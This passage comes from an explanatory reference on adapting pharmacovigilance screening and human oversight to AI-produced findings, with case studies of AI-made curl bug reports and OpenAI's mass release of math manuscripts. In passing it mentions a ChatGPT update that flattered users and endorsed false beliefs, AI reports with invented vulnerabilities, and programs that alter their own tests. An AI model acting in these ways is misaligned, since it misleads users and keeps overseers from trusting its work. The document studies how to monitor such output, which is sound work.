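That version assesses risk using two questions from draft guidance that the FDA published in January 2025, and has no numbered risk levels of its own. The first question is how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence, and the second is how serious the consequences would be if the decision were wrong. Risk rises with greater dependence on the model or more serious consequences. Even if the software is identical, a model that closes drug–event pairs with no human review has much more influence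 than one that changes the order in which reviewers open them.

CIOMS distinguishes two main forms of human control. With a *human in the loop*, a person takes part in each decision. With a *human on the loop*, the system works by itself while people monitor it and check some of its results. CIOMS expects one or the other in any process that matters, and asks organisations that use neither for a documented risk assessment and safeguards. The table gives its advice for particular situations.

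| Situation | Oversight that CIOMS describes |
|---|---|
| Coding drugs and events, removing names | Automation with little human involvement may be enough |
| Software misses serious cases when sorting reports | People read every case it classed as non-serious until someone has found and fixed the cause |
| Assessing links between drugs and events | Often a person in the loop |
| Text from a language model | Reviewers should not rely on it too heavily, and the process must work even when the text is wrong |
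| A system that does worse than people, or carries unacceptable risk | A person controls the final output |

CIOMS also recommends setting targets before testing and measuring people's performance on the same task, since people make mistakes too. An organisation would check a large share of the output at first and check less as results accumulate. After any change to the software, it would focus its checks on what changed. It would keep monitoring even a system that beats people in testing, because the reports the system receives will change.

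### What a reviewer still has to check

If a model has sorted and summarised the cases, the reviewer has to check whether the summary is wrong about any case and whether the model set aside a case that mattered.

The reviewer can find the first kind by opening the original reports for the handful of cases on which a decision usually depends, such as the seven that remained in the earlier example of 30 reports. Reading those in full would show whether the timing, the alternative causes and any rechallenge match the summary, and whether several reports repeat the same wording, as the docetaxel reports did.

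The second kind is much harder to find because the reviewer never sees the case. Suppose a model sets aside 10,000 reports, and ten of them matter. A random check of 200 has only an 18% chance of including one of the ten. To have a 95% chance, someone would have to read about 2,600, which would use up much of the time the model saved. Agencies that want to know what a model discards may do better to plant known important cases among the reports and count how many the model passes on to reviewers, although planted cases will never look exactly like unknown ones.

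People are also poor at this kind of checking. CIOMS cites research showing that people miss rare errors more often than frequent ones, so a reviewer may become less reliable as the model improves. People also tend to accept what a computer proposes, which is called *automation bias*. To counter this, reviewers can be trained on simulated wrong outputs so that they get used to rejecting some. An independent model could also be run alongside the main one, but two models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

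A reviewer with firm expectations may also make the opposite error and reject a surprising result that is correct, and in drug safety a new reaction is always surprising. CIOMS therefore asks staff to question the output while remaining open to it.

Supporters of automation point out that experts spend much of their time on routine work, and that automating it would give them more time for difficult cases. EMA's signal team, for example, could review more pairs in detail, or the same number more thoroughly. The working group warns on its own page that automation aimed only at efficiency and savings could remove what people contribute, above all their judgement of individual cases.

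CIOMS expects organisations to need fewer specialists and acknowledges that the remaining workforce may be less experienced. That could weaken the oversight CIOMS asks for, because reviewers learn to recognise a convincing case partly by reading many unconvincing ones. An agency could therefore have reviewers continue to read some cases themselves, and use their results to check the model regularly.

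## What in a stream of AI-produced findings could play the part of a report, a pair and an expected count?

The AI tools that drug-safety agencies use all work on case reports about patients. An organisation that wants to screen AI-produced findings, such as claimed proofs, software flaws or statistical associations, has no case reports, so it first has to decide what to count.

Several groups have applied parts of drug safety to AI, mostly its reporting systems rather than its statistics. None of the works described here runs a disproportionality screen on AI-produced findings, so the mapping, the three uses and the invented numbers below are this reference's own analysis, with published evidence where it exists.

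### What AI researchers have borrowed from drug safety

Peter Embi proposed the word *algorithmovigilance* in 2021 for monitoring harms from algorithms in healthcare. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea using five practices from drug safety: evaluation after approval, case reporting, common coding, causality assessment and publication of known harms. Anyone in contact with a medical AI system could report an "adverse AI-system reaction". The report would include the system's version, the hardware and software around it, and the sequence of events that led to the error.

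They also adapt the tests that doctors use on a suspected drug. Instead of giving the drug again, engineers look for the conditions that bring the error back (a reproducibility test). Engineers can also remove or replace one component at a time (an *ablation study*) to find which one caused the error, much as a reviewer asks which of a patient's medicines caused a reaction. None of the five practices screens the reports statistically.

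Proposals for AI outside healthcare follow a similar pattern. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends better monitoring of AI after release and discusses government systems for reporting adverse events, including FAERS and VAERS. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues list what such a system must specify: the events to report, the information to give, who reports and when, who receives the reports, and which penalties and protections apply. They would at first require reports only of narrowly defined, severe events, and they warn that broader duties could overwhelm the system with poor reports.

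Existing AI incident databases mostly collect news stories about many different systems. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, argue that analysts can do little with these databases beyond counting rough frequencies. They propose collecting reports about one named system from the people it affects, with an administrator who adds up the reports over time and acts on them. They based the idea partly on VAERS. They also cite an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse false beliefs. OpenAI withdrew the update after many people complained on social media, but a harm that affects few people or is dull to read about could easily go unnoticed there.

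The missing number of users is a problem for these proposals too. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that a higher incident count could mean that an AI system is more harmful or only that it is more widely used. It recommends estimating exposure and harm separately, and says analysts have not agreed on how to compare incident data over time. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) sorts kinds of harm into phases, such as rare emergence and rapid expansion, but its approach also depends on better reporting of exposure.

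### Findings, defects and pipelines

All these proposals concern harm that an AI system does to someone. A finding, by contrast, is a claim about mathematics, software or data, and the system can produce one without anyone suspecting a problem. A case report exists because someone suspected that a drug had hurt a patient, so its closest equivalent is a reviewer's record that one finding contains one defect.

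If the defect record stands in for the case report, the drug corresponds to an *AI pipeline* and the event to a type of error. The pipeline is a particular model version together with its instructions, tools and data. Two other uses of the findings need a different mapping.

| Part in drug safety | Flagging errors that cluster in one pipeline | Flagging claims that many runs reach | Ranking single findings |
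|---|---|---|---|
| Case report | A reviewer's record of one defect in one finding | One run that reaches the claim | Not needed |
| Drug | AI pipeline | The pipeline that ran | Not needed |
| Event | Type of error | The claim | Not needed |
| Expected count | Calculated from the totals | No obvious source | Not needed |
| Number of users, usually unknown | Number of findings checked, often known | Number of runs, often known | Number of findings checked, often known |
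| Reviewers' decision | Whether the errors share a cause | Whether the claim holds | Whether the finding holds |

Someone also has to code the errors, and no vocabulary for AI errors is as widely used as MedDRA. The closest equivalent is the set of codes for medical devices. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* uses 27 international codes for device problems. One covers faulty software operation, and another covers output that differs from what was expected. Codes this broad would put a wrong dose and a misspelt name in the same group. An organisation that reviews proofs or software flaws would probably have to write its own list, and MedDRA's history suggests that coders would still disagree about which terms to use.

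### Errors that cluster in one pipeline

Suppose that reviewers working through findings from several pipelines have recorded 400 defects. (All numbers in this example are invented.) One pipeline accounts for 50 of them. In 40 of the 400, the error is the same, for instance a cited source that does not support the claim. Fifteen defects are on both counts. The expected count is

E = 50 × 40 ÷ 400 = 5,

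and the IC is log₂(15.5 ÷ 5.5) = 1.49, with a lower limit of 0.67 (0.62 by the shortcut formula). The pair is a flag. Eleven defects would have been enough, and chance alone would produce 15 or more only about once in 4,400 tries.

A reviewer who opens the 15 findings might trace the error to a faulty search tool. Engineers could then fix the tool and rerun the pipeline, which would also correct findings that nobody has read yet. The best argument for screening defects is that one review can correct a large batch of findings.

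Eight pipelines and 30 types of error make only 240 pairs, which a spreadsheet can score instantly. Shrinkage is useful here too, because most pairs will have very few defects. Staged review and recorded decisions carry over as well.

The sparse data also limit what the screen can find. With 400 defects spread over 240 pairs, the average expected count is 1.7, and a pair at that level needs six defects to be flagged. An error that has occurred twice will not be flagged, however serious it is.

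*One note in three* (2026) found a cluster of this kind in a study of three AI scribes, which write up notes from medical consultations. One product left out the working diagnosis that the clinician had told the patient. All 53 findings of this type came from that product, and 52 were of high importance. A screen would easily have flagged the cluster. Other kinds of failure occurred across the products and would have stood out much less.

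The 53 findings came from 22 consultations and amounted to about 32 distinct errors. In the invented example, the 15 defects might come from three batches in which one bad input spoiled all the work that depended on it. Reviewers should therefore merge defects with a common origin before counting them, as agencies merge duplicate cases.

### An error that every pipeline shares

If the citation error makes up 10% of the defects in every pipeline, the pipeline with 50 defects has 5 citation errors against an expected count of 5, and the IC is 0. The IC would still be 0 if the error made up half of all defects everywhere, because the count would be 25 against 25 expected. The screen can find only differences between pipelines, because the other pipelines supply the baseline.

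Drug safety has some protection against this, because a large database covers thousands of chemically unrelated drugs. A team reviewing AI findings, by contrast, may be looking at eight pipelines built on two or three language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, and that more accurate models agreed more. A Google model and a Writer model chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

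A shared error is easy to find without an expected count, because a plain list of the most common errors would have the citation error at or near the top. To judge whether its rate is too high, the team could compare that rate with the rate in findings by people, or with a limit set in advance.

### When the number of findings is known

Drug-safety databases don't show how many people took each drug, but an organisation that runs its own pipelines can log how many findings each pipeline produced and how many of them reviewers checked.

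The log can show that the flagged pipeline makes the citation error no more often than the others do. If reviewers checked 4,000 findings and 500 came from the flagged pipeline, the error appeared in 3% of its findings (15 of 500) and 0.7% of the rest (25 of 3,500). But if 1,500 of the 4,000 came from that pipeline, the rate is 1% both for its findings (15 of 1,500) and for the rest (25 of 2,500). The 400 defects and the IC of 1.49 are the same in both cases.

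In the second case the pipeline has only 50 defects of any kind in 1,500 findings, or 3.3%, against 14% for the others. The screen would flag the most reliable pipeline for an error it makes at the ordinary rate, because it makes fewer other errors. The flag would correctly identify citations as this pipeline's main weakness, but it would not be a good reason to trust the pipeline less than its competitors.

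*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a published transfer of the statistics. Its method takes the share of reports about one system, such as a lending algorithm or a vaccine, that come from a group of people, and compares it with a known baseline, the group's share of everyone who used the system. It flags the group when there is strong enough evidence that its share of the reports is more than β times its share of the users, where the analyst chooses β.

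In one version of their test, each group has a running score that starts at zero, rises with each report from the group and falls with any other report. Suppose that the group makes up 10% of users, β is 2 and the weight on each report is fixed at 0.5, though the actual method adjusts the weight as reports arrive. A report from the group then adds ln(1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.34, and any other report subtracts 0.11. With 29 groups and a permitted 10% chance of any false flag, the test flags the group when its score reaches ln(29 ÷ 0.1) = 5.7. If half of all reports come from the group, that takes about 50 reports in total. The limit on false flags holds however often an agency checks the score, whereas an ordinary 95% interval gives no such guarantee if the agency recalculates it every month.

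Dai and colleagues replayed the VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. With β at 2, this version flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. The researchers already knew to examine myocarditis, so the test shows how quickly the method can identify the affected group once someone has chosen the event. They also had to estimate how many people in each age and sex group had been vaccinated.

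Their method also needs an assumption about how often each group reports harms. If a group files at most 1.25 times as many reports per harm as the average, and its share of the reports is at least 1.75 times its share of users, its risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. The test would be usable for AI defects if pipelines replaced groups of people and findings checked replaced users. The assumption would then be that reviewers notice about the same share of the errors in every pipeline.

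That is not guaranteed. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) examined comments that clinicians sent about their scribe software. Many had nothing to do with safety, and physicians varied widely in how they used the product and what they thought of it. Notoriety could also affect reporting, because a reviewer who has heard that a pipeline invents citations will check its citations more carefully. But unlike a drug-safety agency, a review team can assign findings to reviewers at random, hide which pipeline produced them, and plant known errors to measure how many each reviewer catches.

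With so many properties to compare, the largest difference may still be due to chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) tests for this using a fixed list of yes-or-no properties of the test examples, such as whether the input is long. It compares the model's error rate on examples with and without each property, then shuffles the labels and repeats the comparison to see how large a difference chance can produce. The method confirmed five related patterns in a controlled experiment, but with the paper's sample sizes and thresholds it rarely confirmed a difference of 5 to 15 percentage points. A team with a few hundred checked findings would probably also miss moderate differences.

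### Claims that many runs reach

The second use treats each run of an AI system as a reporter. A claim reached by 20 runs might deserve an expert's time more than a claim reached by only one. Agreement between separate sources also strengthened the montelukast signal, where reports came from eight countries.

Runs of one model are much less independent than doctors in different countries. Suppose a single run makes a false claim on 10% of questions. If the errors are independent, five runs will all make the same error on at most one question in 100,000. If the model instead makes the same false claim on the same 10% of questions in every run, all five runs will agree on a false claim for one question in ten.

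Real models seem to be closer to the second case. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on mortgage applications, asked models each question twice, with a different set of documents each time. Google's Gemini was 10.7 times as likely to get the second version wrong when it had got the first wrong as when it had got the first right. The ratio for the other models ranged from 3.0 to 6.8. If the errors were independent, it would be 1.

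*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates the two kinds of error by comparing models' repeated rough numerical estimates for the same question. The answers scattered independently around their average, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03, but the average was itself wrong, and every answer included that error. Averaging more runs reduces the scatter but not the shared error.

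Using a different model helps less than one might hope. In the same study, the average errors of two models had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 in analyses that limited the influence of extreme questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a mean correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

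A standard formula converts these correlations into an equivalent number of independent opinions. If n forecasters are equally accurate and any two have errors with correlation ρ, their average is worth

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent forecasters. At a correlation of 0.77, three models are worth 1.2 and ten are worth 1.3. Ten people at a correlation of 0.2 are worth 3.6.

Voting has the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions, and those that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which model that was.

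These results come from questions whose answer is a number or one of a few options, so two models can easily make the same mistake. A long proof can go wrong in many more ways, so agreement on all its steps would be stronger evidence. It would still be weak evidence if the models had learned the same flawed argument from the same textbook.

Comparing observed with expected counts would also favour claims peculiar to one pipeline. Disproportionality would be high for a claim that one pipeline reaches often and the others rarely. If a claim is true and easy to find, every pipeline reaches it, the observed count equals the expected one, and the screen would not flag it. Some of the flagged claims might be discoveries that only one system can make, but probably many more would be that system's own mistakes.

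For statistical associations, shuffling the data can give a better baseline. Suppose 12 of 20 runs on a medical dataset report that a drug is associated with fewer strokes. Analysts could make 200 copies of the dataset, shuffle the stroke records among the patients in each copy to remove any true link, and run the pipeline 20 times on each. If at least 12 runs agreed on some link of this kind in 6 of the copies, chance would produce that much agreement about 3% of the time. Comparing single runs would be a mistake, because all 20 use the same data and a chance pattern in it can produce the same false finding in every run.

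This takes 4,000 extra runs for one claim and rules out only chance. Shuffling also breaks any link that comes from the patients' illnesses, so an association like the one between insulin and stroke would pass the test easily.

### Ranking single findings

Many findings occur only once, so they will never reach the three reports that a flag usually requires. A proof doesn't need to be repeated, and a flaw in one program may have no counterpart anywhere else. The third use avoids this problem by copying vigiRank, which weights each kind of evidence based on past outcomes. A similar model could score each finding on features such as a working demonstration or a successful test on new data.

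Suppose, again with invented numbers, that experts have checked 1,000 findings and 50 held up. Of the 200 findings that came with a working demonstration, 40 held up, and of the 800 without one, 10 did. If the experts can read only 200 of the next 1,000, they should get about 40 good findings by choosing those with a demonstration and about 10 by choosing at random.

The weights would have to come from the organisation's own records. Caster and colleagues say vigiRank is harder to move to another database than a simple disproportionality score, and they expect refitting the model on the new data to work best. They had 264 real signals to learn from. A team that has confirmed 50 findings can estimate the effect of only a few features with any confidence, and each new model version may change how those features relate to whether a finding is true. Caster and colleagues also note that the total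 score may mean little to an assessor, while some of its components are evidence on their own. Reviewers of AI findings should therefore see the reasons for a ranking as well as the rank.

Some of vigiRank's predictors would probably lose their value. A person may write a fuller report when the suspicion is stronger, but an AI system can write a full and fluent account of every finding with almost no effort, including the wrong ones. A reviewer can then learn little from a report's length, polish or completeness. Evidence that is hard to produce for a false claim, such as a program that crashes when someone runs the demonstration, should remain more useful.

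Any developer who knows the scoring rule can tune a pipeline to score well on it. Doctors who report side effects have little reason to manipulate the scores, but a company or researcher who wants attention for a finding does.

The ranking also affects the data it learns from. In the example, 10 of every 1,000 findings are good but have no demonstration. If experts never open those, the records will show no successes among them, and a refitted model will rank them even lower. Experts could keep 20 of their 200 places for a random sample of the low-ranked findings. With 10 good ones among 800, they would find one about every four rounds. That is slow, but it would let them keep estimating how many good findings the ranking misses.

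### What a machine can check

AI-produced findings have one large advantage over case reports. A doctor can rarely give a patient a suspected drug again, but a team can rerun a pipeline as often as it can afford, and sometimes a program can check the finding itself:

- If a proof is in a formal language, a program can verify every step.
- A reported software flaw may come with an input that makes the program fail, which a computer can run in isolation.
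- If the data and code behind a statistical association are available, a computer can recalculate the result and test it on data that the pipeline has not seen.

Where such a check takes little effort, an organisation should apply it to every finding before any expert review, so it needs no flags to choose which to check. A screen makes sense in drug safety because nobody can settle a drug–event pair by running a program.

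Each check leaves a question unanswered. A valid formal proof may prove a slightly different statement from the one in its title, so a mathematician has to compare the two. An input that crashes a program does not show that an attacker could reach the code that crashes. Recalculating an association confirms the arithmetic, but the patients' illness may still explain the association.

These checks don't measure importance either. A correct proof may answer a question nobody has asked, and a real flaw may be in software nobody uses. Disproportionality doesn't solve this, because it would score 15 misspelt citations above one error that overturns a result. AI pipelines could have their own list of designated events that reviewers read whatever the score, such as fabricated data, a program that alters its own tests, and any claim that would lead someone to act at once.

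## What happened where experts already face AI-produced findings in bulk?

Readers of drug-safety papers, maintainers of open-source software, and mathematicians have already had to sort large numbers of claims that AI produced or may have helped to produce. In each case, it matters how many findings arrived, how the ones that experts examined were chosen, how many held up, and how much effort the reviewing took. The best records come from the software maintainers.

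### Drug-safety papers that rest on disproportionality alone

Until recently, mainly regulators and drug companies ran disproportionality statistics, according to *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*. Anyone can now download FAERS, choose a drug, calculate the scores and publish the flags. Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024), in *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, describe an exponential increase in such papers. They worry that these papers cause unjustified alarm and make true signals harder to find. Nobody seems to keep a running count, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

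It is also unclear how much of the growth involves AI. The 2024 paper attributes the growth to publicly accessible databases, as does *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*. In their later paper on pitfalls, Fusaroli and colleagues list public databases, the deceptive simplicity of the calculation and the rise of language models, but do not estimate how much each contributed. The order of these explanations suggests that the formula came first and that language models made it quicker to use.

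Two recent papers show why it is hard to tell formulaic work from AI-written work. *Pharmacovigilance profiles of three generations of mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists*, about a class of heart and kidney drugs, applies the ROR, PRR, IC and EBGM to FAERS and treats a signal as confirmed when all four agree. *A Real‐World Disproportionality Analysis of Avacopan in Anti‐Neutrophil Cytoplasmic Antibodies Associated Vasculitis* uses the same four scores, and its authors disclose using two translation tools to improve readability. This disclosure is not evidence that a machine chose the drug or drew the conclusions. A short script with no language model could fill in the same tables for thousands of drugs, and a careful researcher writing in a second language may use AI for every sentence. An editor who looked only for AI-sounding prose would therefore often reject the wrong papers.

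The review *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* describes "spin" in several publications that used disproportionality scores to infer that a drug caused an event, to calculate how often the event happens or to rank drugs by risk. If a paper listed 50 flags for a new drug, in the proportions that Evans and colleagues found in British data, about 35 would be known reactions, six or seven would probably come from the patients' illness, and eight or nine would need evaluation. Finding those eight or nine requires reading the cases, which a paper based on the scores alone leaves to others.

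Researchers responded with READUS-PV, a guideline on how to report a disproportionality analysis. It should help readers see which choices the authors made, which matters because reasonable versions of the analysis often give different results. But it covers only reporting, so an author can follow it and still publish an uninformative flag. Its effect also depends on how strictly journals enforce it.

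There is no good figure for how many of the recent flags held up. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* examined whether published signals were genuine alerts or false alarms, but that period ended before language models came into wide use. Agencies do part of the reviewing. About 320 of the pairs that EMA reviewed in detail in 2025 came from the scientific literature, but it is unclear how many began in a paper of this kind. A paper based on FAERS can bring a reviewer case reports that the agency's own screen has already counted.

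Disproportionality scores can't sort these papers, because every flag in them has already passed a score threshold. Recalculating the scores wouldn't help much either, since the flags for docetaxel with anhedonia and lanadelumab with angioedema would still pass if the calculation were perfect.

### Reports of software flaws at the curl project

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and a small team led by Daniel Stenberg maintains it. For several years it ran a *bug bounty*, which paid people who reported security flaws. In 2025 Stenberg, posting as bagder, in *Updated bug bounty stats, six years in*, counted 520 reports. Of these, 78 (15%) were confirmed vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that weaken security, and 104 were ordinary bugs. He marked 11 as "AI slop", and the other 327 failed for different reasons.

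The AI share soon grew. Stenberg, in *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, described reports with invented vulnerabilities and function names, and others that flagged code merely for using a common function. Many were long and elaborate, and a maintainer had to check every claim by hand. The team stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. According to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the team wrote in its new policy that the bounty gave people too strong an incentive to make up problems in bad faith.

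The curl project returned to HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws, in March 2026. According to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, which summarises Stenberg's account, the number of reports doubled again, nearly all of them showed signs of AI assistance, and the share of confirmed vulnerabilities returned to about 15% or 16%. By May the team was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a Stenberg post quoted by the programmer Willison (2026). If 15% are confirmed, one report a day would give about 55 confirmed flaws a year. That fits Stenberg's expectation that curl might publish close to 50 in 2026, which would be a record.

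The recovery is good evidence that AI-assisted reports became more accurate, but weaker evidence that the tools alone were responsible. The bounty had ended, so people had less reason to send in guesses in the hope of money. There is some evidence that better tools played a part from AISLE, a company that sells an AI security tool. It credits the tool with finding five vulnerabilities in curl and quotes Stenberg on "a new breed of analyzer" that had emerged among the bad reports. But AISLE has a commercial interest in this account, and five successes don't show how often its tool is wrong.

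In 2026 the team received a batch of 45 AI-made findings, as Stenberg describes on his blog, daniel.haxx.se. The team initially judged five (11%) to be vulnerabilities, 36 to be ordinary bugs, three not to be bugs, and one to be completely wrong. Following the advice in that last finding would have created the vulnerability it described.

Of the findings in the batch, 11% were vulnerabilities and 91% were real bugs, including the vulnerabilities. The system was good at finding bugs but poor at judging whether they threatened security. Drug-safety reviewers face a similar problem when a flagged reaction is real but already on the label.

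Even if the share of reports that identify real vulnerabilities stays the same, more reports mean more false ones to review. At 15%, 100 reports include 85 that are not vulnerabilities, and 200 include 170. Better reports may also take longer to dismiss, since a flaw in a plausible argument about a real function is harder to spot than a made-up function name. In *Death by a thousand slops*, a blog post of July 2025, Stenberg wrote that each report occupied three or four people, perhaps for half an hour each and sometimes for as long as three hours. If three people spend an hour each, one report a day takes up nearly two thirds of a full-time job. In May 2026 he wrote that he was working more than ever and that his wife had become concerned.

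Could a disproportionality score have helped? Treat the 45 findings as one pipeline and "ordinary bug sent as a security report" as the type of error. Adding the batch to the 520 earlier reports gives 565, of which 140 were ordinary bugs, so the expected count for the batch is

45 × 140 ÷ 565 = 11.2.

The observed count is 36. The IC is 1.65, with a lower limit of about 1.1 by the shortcut formula, so the pair is a clear flag. But the maintainers could calculate this only after judging all 45 findings, when they already knew the pattern. The flag would be useful for the next batch from the same source, which the team could send to the ordinary bug list, except for findings that came with evidence of a security risk.

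Simple checks on each report would help earlier. A program can quickly search the source code to see whether a function named in a report exists. But it can't distinguish an ordinary bug from a vulnerability, which was the question for 41 of the 45 findings. The maintainers made that distinction themselves.

In an informal poll by Stenberg, maintainers of dozens of large projects, including Linux and Firefox, described the same change that curl had seen. A poll of volunteers can show that the experience is common, but it does not measure how many reports each project received or what share were confirmed.

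### 722 mathematical manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results, written by an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, published the results it judged significant enough. The 372 groups make up about 9% of the problems. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) in *On mass-produced math*, OpenAI claims to have solved 63% of the 372 in full and another 27% in special cases.

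Many of the manuscripts came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) counts 300 such manuscripts among the 719 left after three withdrawals, or 42%. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third, and The Economist counted 127, according to The Week's *Mathspocalypse now*. The lower figures may refer to groups of results, since 127 is 34% of 372.

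Mathematicians chose what to read by field and by curiosity. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 manuscripts in his part of number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof. Another number theorist, Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, found even the list of abstracts, about 40 pages long, overwhelming. A mathematician described in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) picked one of his favourite problems and found the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

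There appears to be no public count of how many manuscripts independent experts had read in full by December. The known failures are few. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction in two others that depended on it. OpenAI revised 14 more. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI told Retraction Watch that it had found the problems in an internal audit and had released about half the results without full verification.

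The 17 corrected or withdrawn manuscripts are 2.4% of the 722, but they reflect only the errors found in the first two days, so the true share is almost certainly higher. news.at's *Mathematik und KI* reported in November that the number theorist Frank Calegari considers the manuscripts badly written and some of them wrong. None had been peer reviewed by then. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most to prove correct or fixable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious, among those without a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

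The papers that experts happened to pick can't show which view is closer to the truth, because famous problems attract readers first and OpenAI may have taken more care over them. For example, it had people edit the paper on the Riemann zeta function for readability, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. A random sample would be more informative, even a small one. If a panel drew 30 of the 419 manuscripts without a Lean proof and found three wrong, the error rate among all 419 would probably lie between 2% and 27%.

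In a smaller test with such a design, eleven mathematicians took ten results from their own unpublished papers, so they knew the answers, and gave AI developers a week to prove them. Scientific American reported in February 2026 that OpenAI's chief scientist believed six of its ten proofs had a high chance of being correct, and that experts soon found possible holes in at least one of the six. In the end five of the ten appeared to be correct, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. The October model is newer, so its rate may be quite different.

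### What the Lean proofs changed

A result in the October release took on average the equivalent of three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, but reading a proof can take far longer. If an expert needed 40 hours for each of the 419 unchecked manuscripts, the total would be about 16,800 hours, or ten years' work for one person. Many run to more than 100 pages, so 40 hours is probably too low. Most of these papers have only a few qualified readers, so the work can't be shared across the whole profession, which could otherwise manage even thirty years' work.

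When a result has a formal proof, a computer checks the argument, and a mathematician has to check that the formal statement matches the result the paper claims. The paper on the zeta function has 199 pages, but the formal statement of its main result takes up nine lines, and someone outside OpenAI has rerun the computer check. OpenAI's earlier release of ten results similarly left readers with twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

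Experts now find problems when they compare the formal statement with the claim. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the release's formal statements matched the original problems.

Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge led a study of OpenAI's September proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. His team found that the Lean proof did not match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI thinks the model may have found two different proofs. Because of the mismatch, a reader could not have relied on the Lean check to confirm the argument in the paper.

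In November, a panel of physicists assessed a separate OpenAI manuscript of 1,147 pages on Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. For the central claims, the panel mainly checked that the Lean code agreed with the text, according to the blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock*. The post accepts that check but disputes the importance OpenAI claimed for the result. A Lean check can't establish a result's importance or detect missing credit. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that experts who read the ten earlier results accused OpenAI of using other people's ideas without acknowledgement.

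The share of unchecked proofs may shrink quickly. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic used a group of AI agents to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, in 11 days, and had cut the time to 30 hours by November. As recently as May, a Meta project that claimed to have translated 26 textbooks into Lean turned out to be full of errors. The startup Axiom Math also found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published human papers while formalising one large theorem.

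A disproportionality score would not have helped with the October manuscripts, because each result appears only once or in a few companion papers. Mathematicians could get more from a map of which papers depend on which others, since a single sign error accounted for all three withdrawals. The claimed solution to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem (whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions) relies on two other new results from the same release, both of which Leech and colleagues described as unconfirmed. An expert who checked those two first would also be testing the claimed solution.

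### Which yields can stand side by side

A yield depends on where the count starts, so the table gives the starting point for each figure.

| Items that people examined | Number | What counted as success | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| curl: all reports in six years | 520 | Confirmed vulnerability | 15% |
| curl: one batch of AI-made findings | 45 | Confirmed vulnerability | 11% |
| Ten unpublished results: OpenAI's proofs | 10 | Proof that appeared correct | 50% |
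| Uppsala Monitoring Centre: initial assessments with vigiRank | 194 | Signal | 3.1% |
| EMA: detailed reviews in 2025 | 1,201 | Signal taken to PRAC | 2.7% |

The curl and Uppsala figures both measure the yield from a first look at every item on a list, counting everything people opened. Curl's yield over six years was nearly five times as high, but this is weak evidence about which field is better at choosing what to review. A person or a tool had already judged each curl report worth sending, whereas the Uppsala list came from a formula applied to reports that people had sent in for other reasons. Success also means different things, since a confirmed vulnerability is an established fact about a program, while a signal still needs further work to establish whether the drug causes the reaction.

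EMA's figure can't be compared with the others because it was measured after reviewers had already discarded many pairs. The October manuscripts have no row because there is no list of independent verdicts. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. That would show how often the model produced something OpenAI thought worth releasing, but experts would still have to read a fair sample of the 722 to determine the yield.
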